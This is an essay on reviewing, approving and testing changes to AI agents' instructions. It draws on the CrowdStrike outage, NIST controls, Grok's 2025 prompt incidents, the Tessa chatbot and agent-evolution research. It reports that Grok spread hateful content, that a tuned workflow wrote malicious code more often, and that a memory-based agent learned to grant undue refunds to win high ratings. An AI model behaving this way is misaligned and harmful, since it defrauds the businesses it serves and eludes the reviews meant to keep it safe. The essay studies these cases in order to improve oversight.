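CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a sensor, a program that runs on each customer's computers and looks for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released new sensor code. The code first went through automated and manual tests. CrowdStrike then released it to its own computers, to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

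The sensor also used detection rules, which CrowdStrike updated separately to respond quickly to new attacks. The company describes these rules as configuration data and stresses that they are "not code or a kernel driver". An automatic validator checked each new rule before publication. CrowdStrike did not release the rules in stages, and customers did not have the control over timing that they had with code.

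CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that went unnoticed for almost five months. In February, the company released a sensor version with a new template for rules about how Windows programs communicate with each other. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. The test rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in field 21, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The template passed a stress test on March 5, and four rules based on it worked normally in March and April.

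At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which checked the 21st field for a specific value. The validator approved it because the definition specified 21 fields. On customers' computers, the sensor received only 20 values, so looking for the 21st made it read memory past the end of the list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, which protected computers that had not yet received it. By July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

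CrowdStrike fixed both its code and its process. Its build software now checks that the number of values matches the definition, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Tests put a specific pattern in every field, and the company tests each new rule as well as each new template. The company releases new rules to progressively larger groups of computers, pausing to take measurements at each stage, and customers can choose when to receive them.

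The retailer's January review had a similar gap. The free-text box was empty when the reviewers tested the agent, so they couldn't see how the agent would behave once someone filled it. The courier-strike sentence then went to every customer untested. A run of harmless edits beforehand wouldn't have been much reassurance either. CrowdStrike says it trusted the July rules partly because earlier rules had worked, but none of those had used field 21.

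### Does approval by a board reduce failures?

DORA, a research program that surveys people who work in software teams, found that teams that needed an outside board or senior manager to approve changes tended to deliver software more slowly. It found no evidence that these teams had fewer failed changes.

The finding is a correlation drawn from people's survey answers about their own teams' practices and results. The cause could run the other way, since a company with fragile systems may set up a board because its changes keep failing. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that a board will catch errors that the people closest to the system have missed. Unless somebody had tested the courier-strike sentence, a board that read it would know no more about its effect than the team leader who wrote it.

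An auditor could reply that approval also guards against fraud, which failure rates don't measure. Someone who can both write a refund rule and put it live can pay refunds to friends while the service runs normally. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder and leaves a record. A colleague's review can provide that independence and record with less delay than a board's, provided that the software prevents anyone from skipping it.

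### What carries over to free-text instructions

Version control can store the courier-strike sentence as easily as a number, but the history is useful only if people record their reasons. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. Of the 931 messages that developers saved with these changes, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 were general remarks such as "Update prompts", and only 62, fewer than 7% of all the messages, gave any detail about what had changed or why. The study covered software developers in the early years of prompt-based applications, so the numbers may not apply to support teams or to current practice.

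Prompts in the study also tended to grow, with additions making up 30.1% of the changes and removals only 8.8%. The most common edits were to the instructions and constraints that guide how the model does its task, which are also what the retailer's free-text box contains.

Reviewers learn less from comparing two versions of a text than two versions of a structured setting. If the payment code enforces the refund window, a reviewer who sees 30 change to 45 knows that a customer on day 40 will become eligible. The courier-strike sentence is just as easy to read, but it doesn't let a reviewer predict whether the agent will pay on day 31, on day 60, or whenever a customer mentions the strike.

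A view that shows only the changed lines can also hide a contradiction with the lines that stayed the same. In one project examined by Tafreshipour and colleagues, a developer changed an instruction to write code "in chunks of 400 lines" to chunks of 150, but a later line still asked for the next 400. The researchers used a language model to look for such contradictions, then checked the 205 changes it flagged. They confirmed 15, so about 93% of the warnings were false alarms. The model may also have missed other contradictions.

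The retailer could improve its review by comparing outputs, as Google does. It would run the old and new instructions on the same set of conversations and show the reviewer those in which the agent's decision changed. Because decisions can also vary by chance, it would need to run the old instructions twice to see how many differences to expect without an edit.

Automatic validation can do little with free text beyond enforcing a maximum length or checking that the escalation rule is still present.

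Configuration tests still work in principle, but the rule for choosing which ones to run saves much less effort. The agent's model receives the whole system prompt in every conversation, so every test that uses the model depends on every sentence in the prompt. For these tests, the overlap between D and P is never empty, and any edit to the prompt could change any result. Many teams also have no suitable tests. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to check whether documented prompt changes in 101 projects had worked as intended, but found usable test cases or example inputs in only seven projects.

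Staged release also works for text, since the software can give a new instruction to 5% of conversations. Choosing what to measure is harder. A crash is obvious, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund is likely to give the agent a good rating. The retailer would have to compare each refund with the order's delivery date and the refund policy, and check a sample of refusals to find customers who were owed money.

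Restoring the old text takes seconds, but it doesn't recover refunds the agent has paid or withdraw promises it has made to customers. If the agent has memory, notes from conversations under the new instruction may still influence it. If the provider has updated the model in the meantime, the old text may not produce the old behavior.

### In the code repository or in a separate tool?

Some teams keep prompts with the program code in the version-controlled repository that engineers use, while others keep them in a separate tool with its own editing page and history.

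AWS, Amazon's cloud division, favors keeping prompts separate from application code. Its guide for teams that run agents, *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*, describes five levels of maturity and puts prompts embedded in code at the lowest, because every change of wording then requires a full code release. At the higher levels, prompts have their own version history, changes must pass automatic evaluation before a staged release, and teams can return to an earlier version within minutes. AWS sells the products it recommends for these steps, and the guide gives no figures on whether they reduce failures.

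Meta's experience supports the argument that settings can be changed faster than code. Romano described a faulty setting that had reached four regions of Instagram before engineers identified it. They could reverse it very quickly, whereas a faulty version of the server code would have required another release in all four regions. Meta is considering putting every code change behind a setting so that engineers can switch the change off. A separate tool for settings also suits support staff, who are unlikely to know how to use a code repository.

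The reason to keep instructions and code in a single repository is that they depend on each other. If an engineer renames the refund tool, the instruction that mentions it has to change at the same time. Each saved version then contains the code, the prompt and the tests, so a reviewer can reconstruct exactly what the company approved. CrowdStrike's failure shows the danger of separating them, because the new rule relied on a value that the installed code didn't supply. But using a single repository doesn't ensure that developers document their work. The developers whom Tafreshipour and colleagues studied kept their prompts with their code, and most still didn't explain their changes.

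Facebook combined parts of both approaches by keeping settings under version control and reviewing them like code, but releasing them separately. Engineers installed the code for a new feature first and turned it on later through a setting. That order isn't enough to prevent a mismatch between the code and the setting, since CrowdStrike also released its code months before the faulty rule. A company also has to test the new setting against the code that is running.

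The retailer could reasonably let the support team keep its settings page and have each save create a new version in a repository. Every release would then have a record of the code version, the model version and the contents of all five fields, and the tests would run on that exact combination. The two groups don't have to share an editing tool, as Decagon's split between GitHub and its own console shows.

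The returns policy is harder to include, because marketing staff edit it on the company's website. Meta had a similar difficulty with its trials. It first asked each service's owners to list the settings the service used, but the lists were incomplete and went out of date. Meta now records which settings each service actually reads and uses those records to choose the trials. The retailer could likewise log which documents its agent retrieves and rerun the refund tests whenever one changes.

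## Who should be allowed to write, approve and release a change?

The team leader who wrote the courier-strike sentence also approved and released it without involving anyone else. Accountants would call this a failure to separate duties. Businesses had rules against letting one person complete a payment alone long before they had computers, and similar rules now cover changes to the software that makes payments. These rules are harder to apply to a sentence in a text box. The support staff who know what the agent should do often can't predict how it will respond to an instruction, and the engineers who could review the instruction may not know the refund policy.

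### Clark and Wilson's rules

In 1987, military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets. That year, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error, and so need rules about who may change data and how. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, described in the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards agency.

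In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data, such as account balances, only by running approved programs called transformation procedures. Someone must first certify that each procedure always leaves the data valid if it was valid before. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and a log from which an auditor can reconstruct every operation.

Separation of duties divides a task so that one person can't complete it alone. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, different people authorize an order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment. An employee who did all four could pay for goods that never arrived. With the steps divided, the records of such a purchase wouldn't match unless several employees conspired.

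For the same reason, the model bars whoever certifies a procedure from running it. Otherwise, a programmer could write a payment program with a hidden exception, approve it and then use the exception. The refund agent makes this kind of fraud easy. A team leader could type "Be generous with customers who mention our spring picnic" and tell a few friends to mention it, and the payments would look like ordinary goodwill. To follow the rule, the retailer would have someone else approve the sentence and would prevent the approver from getting refunds through the agent, perhaps by sending employees' own orders to a human.

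Another rule covers input that nobody has checked, such as a form filled in by a customer. A procedure that accepts unchecked input needs certification for every possible input. If T is the procedure, d is any valid data and u is any input at all, then one of these must hold:

T(d, u) is valid, or T(d, u) = d

In the second case, the procedure rejects the input and changes nothing.

The retailer's payment code can meet this standard. It receives an order number and an amount, so a reviewer can confirm that it rejects every nonexistent order and every amount above 200 dollars. The language model can't meet the standard, because customers can type anything and the 500 test conversations covered very little of what they might type. The retailer can instead treat the model's output as unchecked input and have certified payment code decide whether to pay. This works only for conditions that the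 code can check. For example, the courier-strike sentence can't produce any late refunds if the code enforces the 30-day window, but nobody has certified how the agent will choose exceptions if the code allows them.

In this model, the text in the free-text box could be either part of the procedure or input to it. If it is part of the procedure, somebody has to certify each edit as a new procedure. If it is input, the January reviewers needed to approve the agent for every sentence anyone could type into the box. They tested the agent with the box empty, so nobody had approved the courier-strike sentence in either case.

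### Standards and audits

NIST sets out similar requirements in SP 800-53, its catalog of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to use the catalog, and many companies use it voluntarily. Three of its controls concern who may make changes:

- AC-5, separation of duties: the organization identifies duties that different people must perform and sets access rights to match. For example, staff who administer access should not also administer the audit function.
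- CM-3, configuration change control: the organization decides which types of change to control, reviews each one for its effects on security and privacy, records the decision, and monitors changes.
- CM-5, access restrictions for change: only qualified and authorized people may start a change, and the organization must enforce this restriction.

An optional addition, CM-5(4), requires two people to approve a change. NIST expects both to have the skills to judge whether the change is correct, so a signature from a manager who doesn't understand it would not be enough. NIST also suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Another addition, CM-5(5), limits who can change a live system, partly because developers sometimes don't know which business processes depend on it.

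Each organization fills in many of the catalog's details, including which changes to control. NIST's guidance on changes includes operational procedures, and an instruction about how to treat late customers is very close to one. That is a reason for a retailer to list the free-text box under CM-3 along with its payment code, though it could leave the box out and believe that it had complied. AC-5 is also a reason for the retailer to be wary of combined permissions for guidance and tests, like those in Intercom's Fin.

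NIST has not yet published a version for AI agents. It plans several "overlays", which adapt the general controls to particular kinds of system, including single agents and groups of agents. As of its October 20, 2026 update, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has only an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January. That update renamed the project because the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

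Financial auditors have a more immediate interest in who can approve and release changes. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a company listed in the United States must assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must examine them too. Auditors commonly check whether developers can release their own code, and they take a sample of changes and ask who approved each one. If the refund agent pays out enough to affect the accounts, an auditor could reasonably ask the same questions about its instructions. A retailer that logs code releases but not saves on the settings page would have no complete list of changes to sample.

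### Changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that also replies to posts on the social network X. In three incidents in 2025, instructions for Grok went live without effective review. The people involved worked for xAI and were probably not domain editors, so technical skill alone doesn't prevent the problem.

In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt. Users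 did find the instruction that way, but only after one employee's untested idea had reached the public.

On May 14, Grok began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the company acknowledged that it "was circumvented in this incident". It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. xAI reversed the modification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

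xAI made three promises in the statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI updated code that fed into the bot at about 11 p.m. on July 7, and the update restored a set of old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to go along with hateful threads. xAI later identified the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July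 8, but the update was live for 16 hours in all.

A check on edits to the prompt might not have caught this, because the update changed code and the instructions were already there. The reviewer would have needed to see the complete text the model would receive after the update. Yet xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers in an August letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the company carried out "extensive evaluations" before any update. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and said xAI had deleted the instructions and added more testing before release.

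xAI only partly kept its promise to publish the prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically at each release. Later in July, xAI changed the prompt for its new model, Grok 4, and said it had "shared the details on GitHub for transparency", Fortune (2025) reported. Willison linked to that change, which included an instruction to base responses on independent analysis.

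Publication then seems to have lapsed. Around the end of April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products. On May 31, 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed that the last update was six months old, which on its own could mean that the prompts had not changed.

Less is known about the promised checks on employees. In a July 21 letter (U.S. Senate, 2025), members of both houses of Congress asked xAI which of these checks it had put in place. Lim wrote back to a different group of lawmakers in August, and Jewish Insider's report on that letter mentions testing but no restriction on who could change the prompt.

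### Peer review at ABC Legal

At ABC Legal, a US company that delivers legal documents, staff who are not developers review one another's changes. The fullest account is *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* (August 2026), published by Anthropic, which supplies ABC Legal's agents. It relies on ABC Legal's chief technology officer, Brandon Fuller, and gives no figures for rejected changes, bad edits or incidents.

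ABC Legal had given its 1,100 employees access to Anthropic's Claude earlier in the year, and staff across the company began building agents to automate their own work. Some of the early agents ran as scheduled tasks on individual desktops, so Fuller couldn't easily see what people had built, what it cost or whether it had run the night before. He moved the agents to a shared service and had each agent's prompt, tool list, schedule, credentials and memory stored as files in a version-controlled repository.

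People can change an agent only through a pull request, a proposed change that another person can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main copy. Merging also puts the change live. This means the person who approves a change also releases it, but it keeps the running agent the same as the latest approved version.

Fuller spent a week preparing two templates, one for agents that respond to an event and one for agents that run on a timer. He then asked a 15-person committee from finance, marketing, operations and development to build agents by describing them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of them were software developers, but all 15 had a working agent within a week. They trained their colleagues, and within a month the company had about 50 agents running. One account manager, who had never automated anything, took about an hour to build an agent that sends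 court-service records to a customer every day.

Learning the review procedure was harder than using the AI. Fuller had to explain what a pull request was, and some people thought "PR" meant a runner's personal record. "Now they're doing pull requests and sending them to each other," he told Anthropic.

Software also proposes some changes. Agents post their work or recommendations in Slack, where staff reply or react with an emoji. For agents that collect this feedback, a second agent, the Harvester, turns the reactions into labeled examples every hour or day. A third, the Tuner, reviews the examples each week and drafts a change to the prompt or settings, which a person must review and merge. Docketly, a sister company with 50 employees, uses the same method to adjust about 145 sets of rules for routing and handling work. There, a fourth agent copies each approved change into the live database,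 so the review is the only manual step, and a complaint can become a new rule within a week.

ABC Legal thus meets the basic requirement that no change goes live without a recorded approval. It is less clear whether the reviews catch many problems. Two marketing employees might understand an advertising agent's purpose but both miss that a new instruction conflicts with an old one. A pull request can also change an agent's tools or credentials, and reviewing those changes requires different knowledge than reviewing wording. And someone who receives a plausible draft from the Tuner every week, based on colleagues' complaints, has little reason to look for cases where it would do harm.

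Most of ABC Legal's agents start by making recommendations to a person. The company lets an agent act alone once it does at least as well as staff on its task. One agent that checks completed jobs agrees with the compliance team about 98% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often the jobs contain problems, because if 2% of them do, an agent that passed every job would also score 98%.

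### When does a second approver help?

Suppose that one reviewer misses 30% of bad edits. If a second reviewer also misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the two lack the same knowledge, they miss nearly the same edits, and close to 30% still pass. More generally, if each misses a share p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that passes both is:

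p² + ρp(1 − p)

Correlated misses can come from a shared blind spot. Suppose a reviewer misses every bad edit in one category, which makes up a fifth of all bad edits, and 12.5% of the others. The reviewer's overall miss rate is still 30%. The table shows the effect of adding a second reviewer with the same overall rate.

| Pair of reviewers | Bad edits that pass both |
|---|---|
| Each has a different blind spot | 6% |
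| Misses are independent | 9% |
| Both have the same blind spot | 21% |
| Both miss exactly the same edits | 30% |

Choosing a reviewer with different knowledge can matter more than adding another reviewer. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a second reviewer cuts failures by four-fifths if their blind spot differs from the first reviewer's, but by less than a third if it is the same.

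These figures also depend on people reviewing just as carefully when they know someone else will check. If each reviewer becomes less careful and misses 55% of bad edits instead of 30%, about 30% get past both, which is no better than one careful reviewer.

A second approver can help prevent fraud even if they know only what the author knows, because whoever wrote the picnic sentence would have needed an accomplice. Such an approver is less useful against honest mistakes, because a colleague in support would probably find the courier-strike sentence as reasonable as its author did. Without test results, that colleague would have little to add, as would an outside board.

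### What domain editors and engineers each miss

The best-known study of how non-experts write prompts is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. They gave ten people without prompt-writing experience a tool for improving a cooking chatbot built on GPT-3. Participants could use the tool to test a prompt systematically across several conversations, but they mostly tried changes as ideas occurred to them. They often generalized from one success or failure, and expected the model to follow instructions as a person would. GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so the instructions that failed then might work now, but the testing habits depend less on the model. A team leader who asks the refund agent about one strike-delayed parcel, and gets a kind and correct answer, may never ask about a parcel that the strike didn't affect.

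Later work found similar problems with newer models. *Prompting in the Dark* (He et al., 2025) studied 20 people as they wrote and revised prompts that told a model how to label data, with no set of correct answers to check against. After four or more revisions, only nine had improved the model's accuracy. The retailer's support team is in much the same position, since it revises the agent after complaints and has no test results to show whether the last edit helped.

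Training seems to help if it teaches people to state their requirements clearly and completely. In a randomized experiment with 30 novices, Ma and colleagues compared this training with conventional instruction in prompt writing (*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, 2024). The requirements training doubled novices' performance and worked significantly better than the conventional instruction. For the courier-strike sentence, it would have pushed the team leader to specify which dates the strike covered, how late a return could be and what evidence the agent should accept.

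Engineers are more likely to run the tests, but they can miss errors in the policy itself. Suppose the retailer starts selling in the European Union and a support writer adds the instruction "Never discuss refunds after 30 days". This matches the retailer's refund window, so an engineer might approve it after testing that the agent obeys. A lawyer would see that it is wrong for faulty goods, because sellers in the European Union are generally liable for defects that appear within two years.

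Using a language model to review the edit doesn't fully solve this. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski et al., 2024), specialists choosing the better of two answers agreed with the model 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. The checking model in Nöther and colleagues' search also passed most of the harmful configurations. An automatic reviewer may still catch contradictions that tired people miss, but its approval shouldn't replace that of a person who knows the policy.

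For a free-text change that affects payments, the retailer could let anyone in support write the proposal. Someone else, with authority over refund policy, would decide whether the intended behavior is right, and an engineer who didn't write the proposal would check whether the tests show that behavior. Software would then release exactly the version they approved, and neither reviewer could alter it after approval. This process would be far too slow for correcting the agent's greeting, so the retailer also has to decide which changes need less review.

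### Emergency changes

Sometimes there is no time for two approvals. If the refund agent starts promising a refund to everyone who asks, the support manager on duty needs to act at once. But NIST's control for configuration changes does not exempt a change because it is urgent. An older version, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, explicitly includes emergency changes, and the current text refers to "unscheduled" changes.

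A workable emergency rule could let one person stop payments, transfer all conversations to human staff or restore the approved version, but still require a second person for anything that gives the agent more freedom. Under this rule, one person could have paused Grok's replies, as xAI did on July 8. Stopping the agent will make customers wait longer for money they are owed, but paying them late is much easier than recovering money from people who were not owed it.

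When the manager needs to write a new instruction, the software can notify a second person immediately and require a review by the next working day. The edit can also expire unless someone approves it. An end date would have been useful for the courier-strike sentence, which otherwise stays in the prompt after deliveries return to normal.

The retailer should also count how often staff use the emergency route, because a faster route with fewer checks can be dangerous, as CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 showed. If half of all edits go through the emergency route, ordinary approval is probably so slow that staff have learned to avoid it.

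### Very small teams

A shop with two employees can't assign writing, approval, testing and release to four different people. The US auditing standard for internal control, AS 2201, notes that a smaller company may have too few staff to separate accounting duties and may use alternative controls instead.

Several alternatives would suit a small retailer. The payment code can cap each refund and the daily total, which limits the loss from a bad instruction before anyone notices it. An owner who has no time to approve each edit can read the list of edits and a sample of refunds every Friday. The software can hold a new instruction overnight, run the tests and show its author the results in the morning. The author would still have the same blind spots but would see what the agent had done in the tests.

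An outside reviewer, such as the contractor who set up the agent, could approve the few edits that affect money or legal rights. If the owner is the only editor, the main risk is error rather than theft from the business, and test results may be more useful than a second person's approval. Someone else should still write some of the tests, because an owner who doesn't know about the two-year rule for faulty goods won't think to test for it.

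## Does a safety evaluation still hold after an edit?

The retailer's only test result dates from January, when the agent paid undue refunds in three of 500 simulated conversations. Anyone who approves an edit in February or June without a new test is relying on that result. It may be as reliable as it was in January or no evidence at all, depending on the edit and the behavior in question.

### What the January test measured

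A safety evaluation estimates a failure rate. Let c be the agent's configuration (not the refusal criterion, which had the same letter earlier). Let D be the distribution of requests, meaning the kinds of request that reach the agent and how common each kind is. Because a model's answers vary, let p(c, x) be the probability that the agent fails on a request x. The failure rate is then:

f(c, D) = the average of p(c, x) over requests x drawn from D

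The January figure of 0.6% is an estimate of f(c₀, D₀), where c₀ is the approved configuration and D₀ is the mix of customers that the testers simulated. After an edit, the retailer needs to know f(c₁, D₁), where c₁ is the new configuration and D₁ is the mix of customers now writing in. The model and the code have to stay the same, because changing either changes f.

The failure rate can change without an edit if the mix of customers changes. Suppose a tenth of the undue claims in February came from people who blamed the courier strike, and the agent wrongly paid a fifth of those. The failure rate would be 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.5%. An edit can also change who writes in. If it makes the agent lenient about the strike and word spreads, more people will mention the strike.

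### When the result carries over

For a given mix of customers, the new failure rate is the old one plus the effect of the edit:

f(c₁, D) = f(c₀, D) + [f(c₁, D) − f(c₀, D)]

The January test estimates only the first term. Five hundred conversations under the old configuration put no limit on the term in brackets, so the retailer needs some other reason to believe that the new rate is acceptable. There are three possibilities:

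- Enforcement: something that the edit can't reach enforces the property, so the term in brackets is zero.
- Coverage: the evaluation covered a range of configurations that includes c₁, so the reviewers have already measured f(c₁, D).
- A bounded difference: separate evidence shows that the term in brackets is at most some number δ, so the new rate is at most f(c₀, D) + δ.

If none of these applies, the retailer has to measure the property again. Enforcement is mathematically a bounded difference with δ = 0, but a reviewer establishes it by reading code and permissions instead of running conversations.

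If the payment code enforces the refund ceiling, the courier-strike sentence can't make the agent exceed it. But the sentence could still lead the agent to pay 60 dollars to someone who is owed nothing, because the code doesn't check whether a refund is owed. So one edit can undermine one evaluation result and leave another intact. Editing the ceiling field, by contrast, changes the limit that the code enforces.

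Coverage could apply to a change in the refund window from 30 days to 45. The January reviewers tested only 30 days, so they would have to test the new value. If they had also run the conversations at 45 days and found an acceptable rate, the head of support could make the change without another test. Results at 30 and 60 days would also be some evidence about 45, but free text can't be tested this way because the courier-strike sentence doesn't lie between two other sentences. However, the January tests of the window would all have used an empty text box. The configuration has included the courier-strike sentence since February, so a 45-day window combined with that sentence would still be untested.

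The retailer could get a bounded difference by limiting where the courier-strike sentence appears. Suppose that engineers add it to the prompt only for orders due during the strike, and that those orders account for 4% of the test conversations. In the other 96%, the model receives exactly the text it received in January. Even if the agent failed in every affected conversation, the failure rate would be at most:

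0.6% + 4% = 4.6%

That is probably too high to accept, but the retailer could find a better figure by testing only the affected conversations. The sentence the team leader actually wrote goes into every conversation, so this bound doesn't apply to it. The experiments on prompt edits described earlier don't provide a bound either, because they measured the average effect of other edits on other tasks, and this edit could have a much larger effect.

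### Tessa

Researchers tested Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, in a randomized trial. Its supplier later changed how it produced answers, and in May 2023 it gave dieting advice to a woman who had struggled with an eating disorder for years.

The original Tessa led users through eight conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded its development, and it ran on the platform of X2AI, a company later called Cass. Tessa was rule-based, so it chose from replies that people had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the research team improved those replies by reading transcripts from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked users to recall when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote that it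 was when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa replied with scripted praise. The team replaced such replies with more neutral ones.

The researchers could make these edits without the company's engineers, much as the retailer's support team can. Some of their changes caused new faults. For example, after they added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, the function for opting out of messages stopped working properly. Chan and colleagues recommended regular transcript reviews even for a finished program, because later changes could unexpectedly cause problems.

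The trial paper, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), reports on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to MDedge, a medical news service, 352 were in the chatbot group and 348 were on a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by about a fifth of a standard deviation more in the chatbot group. That group also had about twice the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

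These average outcomes over months don't show how often a reply could do harm. Tessa's design gave assurance that it would not recommend a diet, because it could send only prewritten replies and experts could read them all. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said that Tessa "couldn't go off the rails".

NEDA began offering Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not appear to have one. Later that year, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers.

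In May 2023, after news that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its telephone helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field, tried its chatbot, Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

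NEDA and its supplier, Cass, disagree about whether the charity had agreed to the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about it and that NEDA "did not and would not have approved" it. NEDA believed the original closed system was still running. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract and that Cass had kept to its terms. Both organizations apologized.

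Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Rauws said that this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team had not written it. A shared record of every approved reply, with its author and date, could have settled who wrote it.

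Even if Rauws is right that the contract permitted the change, that permission is not evidence that the old results still apply. The generative feature allowed Tessa to give replies that were not prewritten, so the design no longer ruled out dieting advice. The trial had not covered generated answers, and neither organization has published a comparison of the two versions. NEDA therefore had no basis for applying the earlier results to the new version. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all of its content.

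The users had changed as well. The trial enrolled women the researchers had screened, but in May 2023, according to Cass, news coverage drew people who tested the chatbot with many questions about weight loss. Rauws said the chatbot had performed well in most cases, which may be true, but nobody has published a failure rate for either group. As Maxwell pointed out, the advice might seem harmless to most people, but a focus on losing weight can contribute to an eating disorder.

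### A workflow tuned for better code

Tessa's supplier replaced the way the chatbot produced answers. A change can also undermine a safety result when the model stays the same and the new design looks harmless. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the same safety test on an agent before and after software tuned it to write better code.

The agent used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Its workflow (the sequence of steps in which software calls the model) initially had one step, generating an answer. A program called AFlow then revised the workflow over 20 rounds, guided by its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers gave the version that performed best on those problems 160 requests for malicious code from another test set, RedCode-Gen.

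| Result on 160 malicious requests | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the tuned workflow, the model made three independent attempts, and a further step combined them into a final answer. Nothing in that design concerned malware. Shao and colleagues examined the outputs and found that the last step tended to favor the more detailed attempt. In one case, it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message simulating this.

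Making several attempts could also have reduced refusals directly. If each of the three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, and the last step always returned an answer if any attempt produced one, the final refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. But the researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so the three attempts probably had the same outcome more often than this calculation assumes. Adding an instruction to consider safety when combining the attempts raised refusals only to 13.1%.

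The experiment shows that a refusal rate can change after tuning even when the model's weights and the test requests stay the same. The drop from 58 refusals to nine is too large to attribute to the sample of requests. The experiment doesn't show how often tuning has this effect, because the researchers report only one tuned workflow for one model, and that model refused only about a third of the requests before tuning. AFlow also rewrites the code that organizes the model's work, which a support team normally can't do. Still, the retailer would make the same mistake if it judged edits only by how quickly the agent resolved complaints.

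Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of memory by having a simulated customer-service agent store notes on past conversations and the ratings it received. After every ten conversations, they gave it ten test requests. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until it rose suddenly at conversation 60. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten requests are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but a test at conversation 50 would have missed the problem.

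### What model developers test

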